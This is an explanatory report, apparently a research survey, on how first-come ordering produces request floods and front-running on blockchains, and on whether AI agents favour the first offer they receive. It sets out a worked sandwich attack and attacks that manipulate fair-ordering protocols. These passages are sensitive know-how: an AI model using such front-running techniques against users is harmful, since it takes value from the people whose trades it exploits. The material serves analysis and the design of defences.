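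Arbitrum had many duplicates even though it had little blind probing. Zhu counted a transaction as a duplicate if the same sender had sent one with identical contents within the previous two seconds. From mid-February to mid-June 2025, Arbitrum averaged about 68,000 of these a day, with a peak of 644,000, while Base averaged 217,000. Duplicates on Arbitrum fell relative to the other networks after Arbitrum began auctioning a head start in April. However, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) found in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* that about 30 percent of the transactions sent with that head start still failed.

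### What happens to extra capacity

A flood of requests can use up the capacity an operator adds to handle it. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (June 2025) describes this happening on Base. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the network's throughput rose from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas a second, but probing bots took almost all of the increase, and the throughput left for everyone else stayed at about 12 million.

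Flashbots also followed a single successful trade on Base, which earned a bot 12 cents and cost it 2 cents in fees. The bot made about 350 attempts that found nothing for every one that succeeded. If this trade was typical, the bot would have lost money unless each failed attempt cost less than about 0.03 cents. Including failures, the bot used about 132 million units of gas per successful trade, while a simple arbitrage needs as little as 200,000.

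Flashbots develops the kind of auction it recommends as the solution, so it has an interest in this argument. Its own data also show a partial recovery after February 2025, when throughput for other users grew again as speculative trading declined. But its estimate that bots used more than half the gas on several networks is close to that of Solmaz and colleagues, who identified the bots by a different method.

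Wang and colleagues found the same tendency over a longer period. The gas used by probing bots on Base grew 184-fold from March 2024 to its peak in June 2025, while all other gas use grew 11.4-fold. In daily data up to June 2026, a 1 percent higher capacity target was associated with 1.64 percent more gas used by the bots. This is a correlation, and Base may have added capacity when trading was already growing. One possible explanation, from their model, is that new capacity lowers the price of a transaction, which makes more probes worth sending, so the bots take a growing share of each addition until the price reaches its minimum.

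### When failure is free

Algorand follows the first-come rule more closely. Its standard software orders transactions by arrival unless the network is congested. It charges a fixed minimum fee of about a hundredth of a cent, and only for transactions that succeed. Failed transactions never enter a block.

Öz, Rezabek and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of MEV Extraction Techniques on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain*, found 1,142,970 arbitrage trades on Algorand between February 2022 and July 2023. The trades earned at least $251,650, or about 22 cents each. They suspect that bots connect to the network at several points and send a duplicate through each, since failed copies are free and carry no risk. But the blockchain doesn't record failed transactions, so its data can't confirm this.

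A related experiment by Öz, Gebele and colleagues, in *Playing the MEV Game on a First-Come-First-Served Blockchain*, supports the idea that arrival time decides who wins. Two senders competed on a private copy of Algorand. One offered ten times the fee but had a connection 100 milliseconds slower, and it lost in all 500 blocks. On the public network, bots usually closed an arbitrage opportunity within the block in which it appeared, so a bot that waited to see the finished block was usually too late.

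More direct evidence of duplicates comes from Terra Classic, another first-come blockchain with fixed fees. According to Öz and colleagues, Carrillo and Hu found that arbitrage bots there sent several failed transactions for each successful one, which strained the network.

Cheap requests can also crowd out other users' requests. On Algorand, Öz and colleagues found about 266,000 cases in which one sender's transactions of a single type filled at least 80 percent of a block. Most were harmless, such as companies paying out rewards, and only 53 came from arbitrage bots. In one of those cases, a bot filled about 95 percent of a block with 603 trades. The team estimates that anyone could congest the network with about 3,000 small payments, for roughly 30 cents in total. Algorand would then switch to ordering by fee, which would let the attacker pay to get ahead of others. The team proposes this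 as a possible strategy and does not report anyone using it.

Like Algorand, an ordinary booking website usually charges nothing for a failed attempt. An AI agent also pays for most of its reasoning before it acts. Once the agent has prepared a booking request, ordinary software can send it a hundred times without calling the model again.

### Getting around a limit on each account

One remedy is to limit how many requests each account can send, but whether this works depends on how hard it is to get another account.

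Outside finance, first-come ordering produces floods of requests for expired internet domain names. When an owner lets a name lapse, the registry eventually deletes it, and the first registrar to ask for it can register it again. Drop-catching services compete to do this for buyers. Registries limit the connections available to each registrar, so the services acquired more registrar accreditations. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) found that these services controlled more than 75 percent of accredited registrars. They made over 80 percent of all attempts to create a domain name but accounted for at most 9.5 percent of successful attempts.

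The copies formula explains why the limit didn't end the contest. Suppose the repair shop accepts one request per account, and each account costs four cents to set up. Each request now costs five cents in total, and each agent sends 18 from 18 accounts. The shop receives 180 requests instead of 900, but the agents still spend $9 between them. Mazorra and colleagues treat limits on connections the same way, adding the price of opening new ones to the cost of a request.

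The limit holds only if an extra account costs more than it can bring in. If all ten agents have one request each, a second request would raise an agent's chance from one in ten to two in eleven, which is worth 82 cents. The request costs one cent, so an account for a single contest would have to cost at least 81 cents. If the agent could use the account in a hundred such contests, the account would have to cost at least $81. A lottery that allows one entry per account has the same weakness.

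Extra accounts also make it harder to tell how many competitors there are. Öz and colleagues counted 45 arbitrage addresses on Algorand, then reduced these to 32 players by tracing their funding. One address had funded twelve others. On Base, probing seemed to come from many separate programs, but Flashbots traced the profits and found that two operators were responsible for more than 80 percent of the probing. Neither finding proves that the operators were avoiding a limit, but a system that counted requests by address or program would have missed these connections.

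### What a charge for failed requests changes

If each copy cost ten cents instead of one, the agents in the example would send 90 copies in total instead of 900. The shop could handle that many, but the agents would be no better off, because they would still spend $9 between them. In the probing game, too, making the charge ten times higher cuts the number of requests to about a tenth and leaves the players with no profit.

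Base provides the best test so far of how a higher charge affects volume. It introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it in steps until February 2026. Wang and colleagues report that the probing bots' share of gas fell from 27 percent to around 10 percent. The bots' gas use fell by 40 percent after the introduction and by 55 percent after the first increase, while other use grew by 9 and 19 percent. After the next two increases, the bots' use rose by 104 and 48 percent, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. Their share stayed mostly below 10 percent from March to June 2026.

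The effect on Arbitrum was weaker. The network doubled its minimum price in January 2026, and bots used 23 percent less gas over the next 90 days than over the previous 90. But everyone else used 16 percent less, so the bots' share fell only from 21.5 to 20 percent. Wang and colleagues still take this as a sign that the higher price discouraged bots more than other users. Because both groups used less gas, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the price.

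A charge also has to cover requests that achieve nothing but end without an error. On Base and Optimism, fewer than one in 5,000 of the largest bots' transactions formally failed. The rest looked up prices, found nothing worth trading and ended normally, so a penalty only on errors would have missed almost all of them. Similarly, an agent could ask the repair shop to book the next free slot if there is one, and the answer "nothing free" would count as a successful reply.

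Wang and colleagues discuss charging for the computation a transaction reserves instead of what it uses. A probing transaction typically reserves enough computation for a full set of trades but uses only a fraction of it when it finds nothing. Monad, a newer blockchain, charges for the whole reservation, which makes an unsuccessful probe cost more. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a charge for holding a place in a computing queue even if the agent never runs the job.

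Some networks instead filter out failed transactions before they reach a block. This keeps the ledger uncluttered, but losers again pay nothing for failing. Solmaz and colleagues warn that the flood may then hit the sequencer, which still has to examine every transaction to find the ones that fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the filter may need rate limits or a separate fee to protect it.

Fees have an advantage over spending on faster cables because somebody receives the money. If the repair shop charged one cent per request, it would collect the agents' $9, less the cost of handling 900 requests, and could use the money to lower its prices. But the shop would also profit from the contest. Mazorra and colleagues point out that when requests are cheap, a sequencer captures almost the full value of the opportunity through fees. Whether the sequencer gains from more requests depends on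 what they cost to process and how many ordinary users they drive away.

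## When can one agent get ahead of a request it has seen?

Front-running, unlike probing for unseen opportunities, works only if the attacker learns of a request while it is still pending and the ordering rule lets a later request take effect first. If agent A has asked for the $10 repair slot and agent B can read the shop's waiting list, B profits only if it can still get ahead of A.

### A sandwich attack, step by step

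If B takes the slot, A's request fails. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021) call this destructive front-running in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*. In a sandwich attack, by contrast, the attacker needs the victim's request to succeed, because the profit comes from trading just before and just after it.

Many blockchain exchanges set prices by a formula. The exchange holds a pool of dollars and tokens, and the two amounts multiplied together must stay the same after every trade. This determines how many tokens a buyer gets for their dollars, and each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

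Suppose the pool holds $8,400 and 840 tokens, so a token costs about $10 and the product of the two amounts is 7,056,000. A user sends a request to spend $600 on tokens. An attacker sees it in the public mempool and places one trade before it and one after. Ignoring fees, the trades go as follows.

| Trade | Dollars in the pool afterwards | Tokens in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker pays $600 for 56 tokens | 9,000 | 784 |
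| User pays $600 for 49 tokens | 9,600 | 735 |
| Attacker sells 56 tokens for $679.65 | 8,920.35 | 791 |

Without the attacker, the user would have received 56 tokens. The attack costs the user seven tokens and earns the attacker $79.65.

Users can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. If this user had refused to take fewer than 54 tokens, the attacker could have spent only about $159 before the user's trade and would have earned about $23. But a strict limit makes the trade fail more often when the price moves for other reasons.

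Qin and colleagues found 750,529 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between December 2018 and August 2021, with a total profit of $174 million, or about $232 each. They measured $541 million of extraction in all, but the rest came from arbitrage and from buying the collateral of under-secured loans, which often involve no front-running. The attacks continued after that period. *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools* cites a public dashboard on which about a third of Ethereum blocks contained at least one sandwich.

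An attacker can copy a request without understanding it. Qin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reproduces a pending transaction for the attacker's benefit without analysing its purpose. They estimate that it could have earned $35 million over the same 32 months.

### Pending requests on a shared board

Agents give rivals the same chance to act first when they post pending requests where rivals can read them. Suppose agent A writes "booking the last slot" on a shared board before it contacts the shop. A rival that reads the note can contact the shop first. Among agents with one owner, the note prevents duplicated work, like the task files that Carlini's agents used.

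Pending bids carry a similar risk. If bidding for the slot closes at noon and A has posted $6, agent B can post $6.01 a moment before noon. A would have paid up to $10 but has no time to raise its bid. B also learns from A's bid that the slot is worth at least $6, without working out the value itself.

A sandwich attack would require a price that rises with demand and a right to resell. A market for computing time could have both. If agent A announced a large purchase of computing hours, agent B could buy some first, wait for A's purchase to raise the price, and then sell. The market could prevent this by making reservations non-transferable, but B could still take hours that A needed.

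A language model may be too slow to exploit a request that is pending for only a few seconds, but it could write a short program that monitors the board and responds in milliseconds.

Landers and Marsh (2025), in *MEV in Multiple Concurrent Proposer Blockchains*, analyse a close parallel in networks where several computers publish blocks at once. Other participants can read these blocks before the network fixes their final order, which it does roughly every 300 milliseconds. A bidder with a faster publisher can wait to read a rival's bid and still get its own into the same round, where a fixed rule may put it first without the bidder having to pay for the position.

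### Bidding wars for position

On most fee-ordered networks, overtaking costs money, and the rival can overtake in return. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) documented the resulting bidding wars on Ethereum. Miners normally put the transactions offering the highest gas price first, and senders could replace their pending transaction with a copy that offered more. Replaced bids never reach the blockchain, so the researchers recorded them by running their own computers on the network for nine months.

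One bidding war in November 2018 began when somebody, apparently by mistake, offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. Anyone who bought the token elsewhere and sold it to this buyer could make 0.79 ether, then worth about $267. One bot sent 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and another sent 43 in 12.1 seconds. The bidding opened at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. After about five seconds, the first bot placed the winning bid of 134 gwei, which cost it $5.13 in fees. The other bot's failed attempt also went into the block and cost it about $1.50.

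The bots kept bidding for several seconds, presumably because they had not yet seen the new block. The last bid was 8,856 gwei. At the winner's gas usage, it would have cost about one ether, more than the prize.

The two bots spent less than $7 on a $267 prize, so this contest wasted little of its value. Daian and colleagues suspected that bots were keeping bids low through unspoken cooperation, and found that winners of such contests kept most of the revenue on average. Winners later kept less. *Time Is Money* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Flashbots' auction system in which the winners of arbitrage opportunities paid validators a median of more than 90 percent of their reward.

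### Does first-come ordering prevent front-running?

Under first-come ordering, a higher fee no longer buys a better place. Agent B can overtake A only if B's request arrives earlier despite being sent later, which can happen when A's request takes a slow route. Suppose A's request needs 200 milliseconds to reach the shop's server but passes through a computer where B can read it after 50. If B then takes 10 milliseconds to prepare its own request and 60 to deliver it, B's request arrives 120 milliseconds after A sent its request, and the server correctly records B as first.

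Flashbots' *Can First Come First Served-Based Transaction Ordering Prevent Front-Running?* expresses the general condition for a network in which many computers, called nodes, record arrivals. Front-running is possible if

2 × *a* + *t* − *d* < *ε*.

Here *a* is both the time a message takes to reach the attacker and the time the attacker's reply takes to reach most nodes. The attacker takes *t* to prepare the reply, and the original request takes *d* to reach most nodes. The left side is therefore how far the attacker's reply lags behind the original request. The uncertainty in network delays is *ε*, and nodes cannot reliably tell which of two requests came first if they are less than *ε* apart.

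Flashbots estimates *a* at 50 to 200 milliseconds for a well-placed attacker, *t* at up to a few tens of milliseconds, and *d* at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The attacker's request would then arrive anywhere from 895 milliseconds before the original to 350 milliseconds after it. With *ε* at 100 to 300 milliseconds, front-running is possible over most of that range. If senders contacted most nodes directly, the attacker would lose the advantage of a good position and its request would arrive 205 to 450 milliseconds after the original, which would prevent only some attacks. These estimates are rough, but they show that first-come ordering protects A only when B has no faster path.

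B cannot react to A's request if it goes straight to the server over a connection that B cannot read. This privacy protects A from B, but A still relies on the server's operator to report the arrival order truthfully. An operator who reads A's request could put its own request first and claim that it arrived earlier.

### Ordering by committee

A committee of nodes can replace the single operator. *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of protocols that do this in three stages. Each node first tells the others the order in which it received the requests. The nodes then agree on whose lists to count. Last, they combine those lists into a single order, which should put one request before another if a large enough share of the lists does.

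A dishonest node can still misreport its own list, so the committee must be large enough for the honest lists to outweigh the false ones. When network delays have no known limit, it needs more than 4*f*/(2*γ* − 1) nodes, where *f* is the number of dishonest nodes and *γ* is the share of nodes that must agree on an order. With one dishonest node and *γ* at three quarters, the committee needs at least nine nodes.

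Even an entirely honest committee may be unable to follow the majority. Suppose agents A, B and C each ask three nodes for the same slot:

| Node | Arrived first | Arrived second | Arrived third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | A | B | C |
| Node 2 | B | C | A |
| Node 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three nodes received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A. Whichever agent gets the slot, a majority of nodes received another agent's request before the winner's. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Kelkar and colleagues prove that when requests can take long enough to arrive, no protocol can always follow the majority order while keeping the nodes in agreement and processing requests in reasonable time.

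They therefore weaken the guarantee. If enough nodes received A before B, A must not be in a later batch than B, but the two may share a batch. The protocol puts all the requests in a cycle into one batch and uses another rule to order them. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting by transaction identifier. The weaker guarantee is little help to agents that want a single slot, because an agent gains nothing from being in the same batch as the winner.

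Other weakened guarantees leave similar gaps. One protects A only if every honest node received A's request before some moment and B's after it, so B can still get ahead by reacting fast enough. Another, bounded unfairness, limits how many places a request can lose. In simulated attacks, a system built by He and colleagues reduced the maximum distance any transaction was moved from about 300 places to 34. That would be a large improvement for requests that can all succeed, but an agent that loses one place can still lose the slot.

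An attacker can also create cycles deliberately. *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering* (Vafadar and Khabbazian, 2023) shows how an ordinary client can do this with two valid requests, X and Y, even if every node is honest. Suppose all nodes receive three bookings in the same order. The attacker times X and Y so that a third of the nodes receive X, Y and then the bookings, another third receive Y, the bookings and then X, and the rest receive the bookings, X and then Y. Two-thirds of the nodes then have X before Y, two-thirds have Y before the bookings, and two-thirds have the bookings before X. This cycle puts all five requests into one batch, and the tie-breaking rule may reverse the order of the bookings even though every node agreed on it.

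A later request can also reach most nodes before an earlier one. *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering* (Feng, Wu and Liu, 2026) describes an attacker who does this by combining several fast routes. Suppose A's request takes 100 milliseconds to reach each of three honest nodes. B learns of it early through a corrupted node and alerts two helpers in different cities, who send identical copies of B's own request. The first helper's copy reaches node 1 at 90 milliseconds but the other nodes at 130, while the second helper's copy arrives before A's request only at node 2. Neither copy alone would reach a majority of the nodes before A's request, but with both, two of the three honest nodes truthfully report that B's request came first.

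Feng and colleagues simulated the attack with measured internet delays and 101 nodes, some of them corrupted. B's reply ran before A's request in 79 percent of workloads with one set of delays and 90 percent with another. They also prove that a quick reply can produce the same arrival records as a request that B actually sent first. A rule based only on arrival records can't distinguish the two cases, so it will get one of them wrong.

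Their partial remedy groups nearby nodes into regions and gives each region one vote. In simulations with 21 nodes, this roughly halved the attack's success rate. It also reversed fewer than 2 percent of the ordinary request pairs whose order all honest nodes agreed on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead propose a lottery weighted by bids, designed to make overtaking unprofitable.

### Hiding requests until the order is fixed

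The other approach is to prevent rivals from reading a request in time to get ahead of it. With a private mempool, the sender submits the request directly to the operator that orders requests, and everyone else sees it only after the operator has fixed the order. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of research on MEV, describes a study of Arbitrum, Optimism and zkSync covering about three years. The researchers found no ordinary sandwich attacks and attributed this to the lack of public mempools on these networks.

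The operator of a private channel can still read every request, and could act on one or sell early access to it. Attackers also benefit from private channels. Mancino and Sevim cite another study, covering May 2020 to March 2022, in which 48 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum went through Flashbots' private channel. A booking website already has a private queue if customers cannot see each other's requests, but this gives them little protection if the company running the website also runs agents that compete for the slots.

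Commit-then-reveal hides a request's contents from the operator as well. The agent combines its request with a random number and sends only a hash of the two. After the system fixes the order of the hashes, the agent publishes the request and the number, and the system checks them against the hash before carrying out the request. B can't overtake A's request because the order is already fixed by the time B can read it.

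The weakness is that an agent can choose not to reveal its request. It could commit to twenty appointments, wait to see how its principal's day develops, and reveal only the one it still wants. Flashbots calls this the free option problem and warns that it encourages spam. Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach explain in *On the limits of encrypted mempools* that it also lets attackers guess at little cost. An attacker can place hidden trades around a transaction that looks valuable and reveal them only if they land in the right positions.

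The system could require a deposit that agents lose if they fail to reveal their requests. Because the requests are hidden, it would have to charge the same deposit for all of them. A deposit large enough to discourage attacks on the most valuable request would be excessive for a $10 repair slot, and an honest agent whose connection failed would lose it.

With threshold encryption, an agent cannot withdraw its request by not revealing it. The agent encrypts the request with a public key, and each member of a committee holds part of the matching secret key, so no single member can read the request early. The system fixes the order of the encrypted requests. Enough members, perhaps two thirds, then combine their parts to decrypt the requests, and the system carries them out in the fixed order.

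If enough committee members collude, however, they can decrypt requests early. Garimidi and colleagues stress that this leaves no public evidence, whereas other members can see an attempt to rewrite the blockchain's history. A committee could order requests honestly and still leak their contents, and nobody could prove it or punish those responsible. Alternatives rely on secure hardware, which users must trust, or on puzzles that take a long time to solve, which make the moment of decryption hard to control.

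Decryption can also expose requests that the system never carries out. In the simplest designs, the committee publishes a key that opens every pending request, including those that did not fit into the block. *SoK* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a survey of encrypted mempools, lists this lack of privacy among the problems that later designs have addressed. zkSecurity describes a remaining danger in which an attacker who assembles a block can fill it with computation-heavy transactions so that the target, placed near the end, is decrypted but not executed. Rivals then know what the sender wants and can act first.

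Even without collusion, an encrypted request reveals when it was sent, its length, the network address it came from and often who is paying what fee. An attacker may be able to use these details to guess the request well enough to get ahead of it. For example, if an agent always sends an encrypted request within a second of a cancellation notice, its rivals can infer what it wants. Senders can add padding, wait a random time or use an anonymity network, but each of these uses more bandwidth or adds delay. Fees are the hardest to hide, because a system that cannot check whether senders can pay may fill up with worthless requests.

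Vafadar and Khabbazian point out that encryption does not stop blind front-running, in which the attacker wants to be first and hardly needs to know what other requests contain, for instance when buying a token in short supply. The ten agents that all know about the $10 slot are in this position. Hiding a request is more useful to an agent that has found something its rivals have missed, such as an unadvertised appointment.

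### Back-running after the order is fixed

B can back-run A without getting ahead of it, by waiting for A's booking to go through and then asking for the appointment that A gives back. Hiding A's request until its place in the order is fixed prevents B from getting ahead of it, and so prevents a sandwich. But the request must eventually become readable, and whoever reads it first has the best chance of responding. Flashbots warns that hiding transactions may reserve back-running opportunities for the one or few nodes that see the decrypted transactions first.

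Back-running can also be useful. Traders who bring prices back into line after a large purchase are back-running it, and an agent that picks up a returned appointment keeps it from going unused. In *Encrypt The Mempool!*, a forum discussion of two draft proposals for Ethereum, one commenter worries that encryption could discourage useful back-running and leave users with worse prices.

A loses nothing when B takes the appointment that A gave back, so the shop has no reason to forbid it. The shop still has to decide who hears about the appointment first. An insider who hears first can take it. If the shop tells all ten agents at the same moment and serves the first to reply, they have a reason to race again.

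## Do AI agents favour whoever answers first?

AI agents can end up racing even where nobody has designed a queue. Suppose a customer's agent asks the agents of ten repair shops for quotes, which are spread evenly between $100 and $210. If the customer's agent accepts the first quote that meets its requirements, the fastest shop gets the job and the customer pays $155 on average. If it waited for all ten quotes and took the cheapest, the customer would pay $110 on average.

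If a customer's agent takes the first acceptable quote, a lower price doesn't help a shop that answers second. Each shop would have reason to spend money on answering sooner, and to charge as much as the agent will accept. The agent's habit has the same effect as a first-come, first-served rule, and rewards speed much as a stock exchange's rule does.

### The first offer in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for a tendency to favour whoever answers first in a simulated market built at Microsoft Research. Language-model agents act for both the customers and the businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals that list items and prices, and pays for one. It can check for new messages at any time, so it can wait for more proposals before paying.

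The customers wanted either a Mexican meal or work from a contractor. Each customer asked for one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase counted as a success only if it included all of them. Their agents had instructions to find the cheapest business that met the whole request. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models.

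To measure the effect of position in the search results, the team listed three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last position 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

Another test recorded whether agents accepted the proposal that reached them first, second or third. Here the stronger models were anything but neutral. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's own summary of the study, gives these shares:

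| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Across both kinds of business, agents that completed purchases chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first. The smallest advantage, 4.5-fold, is below that range. It came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent when hiring contractors. The open model Qwen3-14B accepted no proposals, probably because it often failed to complete a payment.

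All the shares in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about fifteen purchases. That is enough to show that a model which took the first proposal fourteen times was not choosing at random, but too few to distinguish a 10-fold advantage from a 30-fold one, because the third proposal's share comes from one or two purchases.

It is also unclear how much customers in this test lost when their agents accepted the first proposal. Bansal and colleagues state that the businesses in the search test were identical, but for the proposal test they report only the order of arrival. If the proposals were identical too, the customers lost nothing, though accepting the first proposal does harm customers when a better one arrives later.

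A different experiment gives some evidence of such harm. The team raised the number of search results from three to a hundred and measured consumer welfare, the value customers got from their purchases minus what they paid. In the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposal is more likely to be bad. Long lists may also have confused the models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

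Microsoft warns that the bias could push businesses to compete on response speed instead of quality. The prediction is reasonable, but the simulation could not test it because the businesses' agents did not learn from lost sales or invest in faster replies.

### Do newer models compare their options?

Agents may choose well among the options they can see but stop looking too early, which would explain the difference between the two tests. A list of search results shows every business at once, but when proposals arrive one by one, an agent that accepts the first never considers the others.

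These were 2025 models, and the closest studies of 2026 models examine related choices instead of repeating the arrival test. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional people and places. The first page of search results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. An agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

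Some of these errors came from stopping early. After seeing the misleading document listed first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did so in 43 percent of the trials where it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the correct document and still gave the wrong answer 69 percent of the time. The comparison with supplying all the evidence at once is an imperfect guide to shopping, because doing so removed the effort of opening documents as well as the early decision.

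*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotel rooms, with complete offers shown side by side and each choice presented in two orders. Five small models picked the first room listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the rooms, although some still favoured an early or late position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards early options among AI shoppers, so order still affects some models even when they see the offers together.

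Stronger models can also stop too soon when a list is long. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated online shops that promote some products over others without giving false information. In the largest shop, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the best of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. It succeeded in 90 percent of attempts when the shop used no promotion. When the shop used sponsored placement, biased ranking and six other sales techniques, the model failed in all fifty attempts, each time buying an acceptable product after looking at only the first page.

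In a smaller shop, the team moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The product gained from its prominence even though agents had already been looking at it in most attempts, so arriving early may not be the only way for a seller to win without a better offer.

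### What an agent gives up to answer sooner

A language-model agent spends much of its response time making its decision, so answering faster often means using a smaller model, reasoning less or skipping checks. A trading firm, by contrast, can buy a faster cable without changing its trading decisions.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a trading simulation and in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where characters keep moving while the models choose their next action. The simulation replayed one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares. All agents saw the same information, and when a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, the agents that answered sooner traded at better prices.

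The team used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Computers can process these numbers faster when each one uses fewer bits, but the results are less exact. Their method, FPX, takes a model that uses 8 bits per parameter and switches a chosen share of its layers, the successive stages of its calculations, to 4 bits, starting with the layers whose output this changes least. This lets a user trade accuracy for speed in small steps.

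| Layers at 4 bits | Trading model's response time | Return in one day | Fighting model's response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

The trading model in the table has 14 billion parameters and the fighting model has 3 billion. The fighting model's opponent was an uncompressed copy of itself that took 349 milliseconds to respond. Both models did better as light compression made them faster, but with more compression they made so many bad decisions that the extra speed no longer helped.

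The fall in performance is much better established than the exact peak. Kang and colleagues ran 40 matches between each pair of models, so the rise from 72.5 to 80 percent amounts to three more wins, which could be luck. At 12.5 percent, the model won only five matches. The trading returns come from a single day, so they are weak evidence of what such an agent would normally earn.

The best balance between speed and quality also depends on the task. In trading, a model with 7 billion parameters answered in 386 to 619 milliseconds, faster than the best version of the larger model, but lost between 3 and 13 percent of its money. Speed helped more in the game, but responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no further advantage because a character can perform only about five actions a second. In the simulated exchange, an agent's profit fell gradually as its responses slowed. If the first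 agent had taken everything, as in the contest for the repair slot, the best balance would probably have favoured speed more.

Reasoning less can lead to worse decisions because a model may reason longest about the cases where reasoning helps most. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. The system rejected any sample whose answer came too late. With a 2.1-second limit, reasoned answers that arrived late would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. In an earlier test without a deadline, reasoning cut the average loss from bad decisions by 79 percent. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided well even without reasoning, and the team detected no clear benefit from letting it reason longer.

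Current frontier models still struggle with tasks that don't pause while they decide what to do. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested them on a hundred small games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of the games at normal speed and 75 percent when the games paused for its decisions. More reasoning raised its score by one point at normal speed and by eight points on versions of the tasks that did not require quick reactions.

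When Astra could write code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and clicked between its responses, which raised its score at normal speed to 31 percent. *Program Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that speed and quality need not conflict if a model's abilities can be turned into a fast program.

A repair shop could do something similar by having its agent write a program that sends a quote from a price list the instant a request arrives. The quote might be accurate for a routine job, but the program could miss an unusual detail in the request or offer an appointment without checking whether a mechanic is free. The shop would still win business from customers whose agents accept the first quote.

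### Making the deciding agent wait

The simplest remedy is for the customer's agent to set a deadline and compare the quotes that arrive before it. A shop would still have to meet the deadline but would gain nothing by answering earlier. In the example, the cheapest of four quotes would cost $122 on average, compared with $155 for the first one and $110 for the cheapest of ten, so most of the saving comes from waiting for the first few quotes. The saving could be larger in practice, because shops that expect a comparison have a reason to lower their prices.

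Bansal and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy for first-proposal bias. Results from Xiao and Yu, and from Kireyev, suggest it would help many models, but neither study had sellers sending offers at different times.

The deadline must leave enough time for a careful answer. Barazandeh and colleagues also ran a small open model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79 percent to 1.4 percent. A deadline that gives one shop's agent enough time could therefore be too short if ten shops' agents use the same busy model provider.

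Telling an agent to be patient may not be enough. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol written advice to search widely and check its choice before buying, which raised its success rate in the largest shop from zero to 13 percent. When they built the same advice into the software around the model, success rose to 80 percent. The software had the model write down the customer's requirements at the start, and provided a tool for checking whether the search was complete and whether any missing fact could change the choice. Success was 67 percent with the checking tool alone and 7 percent with the written requirements alone.

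In a test with a smaller shop, these additions made purchases take 2.6 times as long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) likewise reports that, in experiments with smaller models, enforcing a rule for when to stop searching generally worked better than just stating it. Ordinary software could enforce a deadline in the same way, by holding back every quote until the deadline passes so that the model has no early offer to accept.

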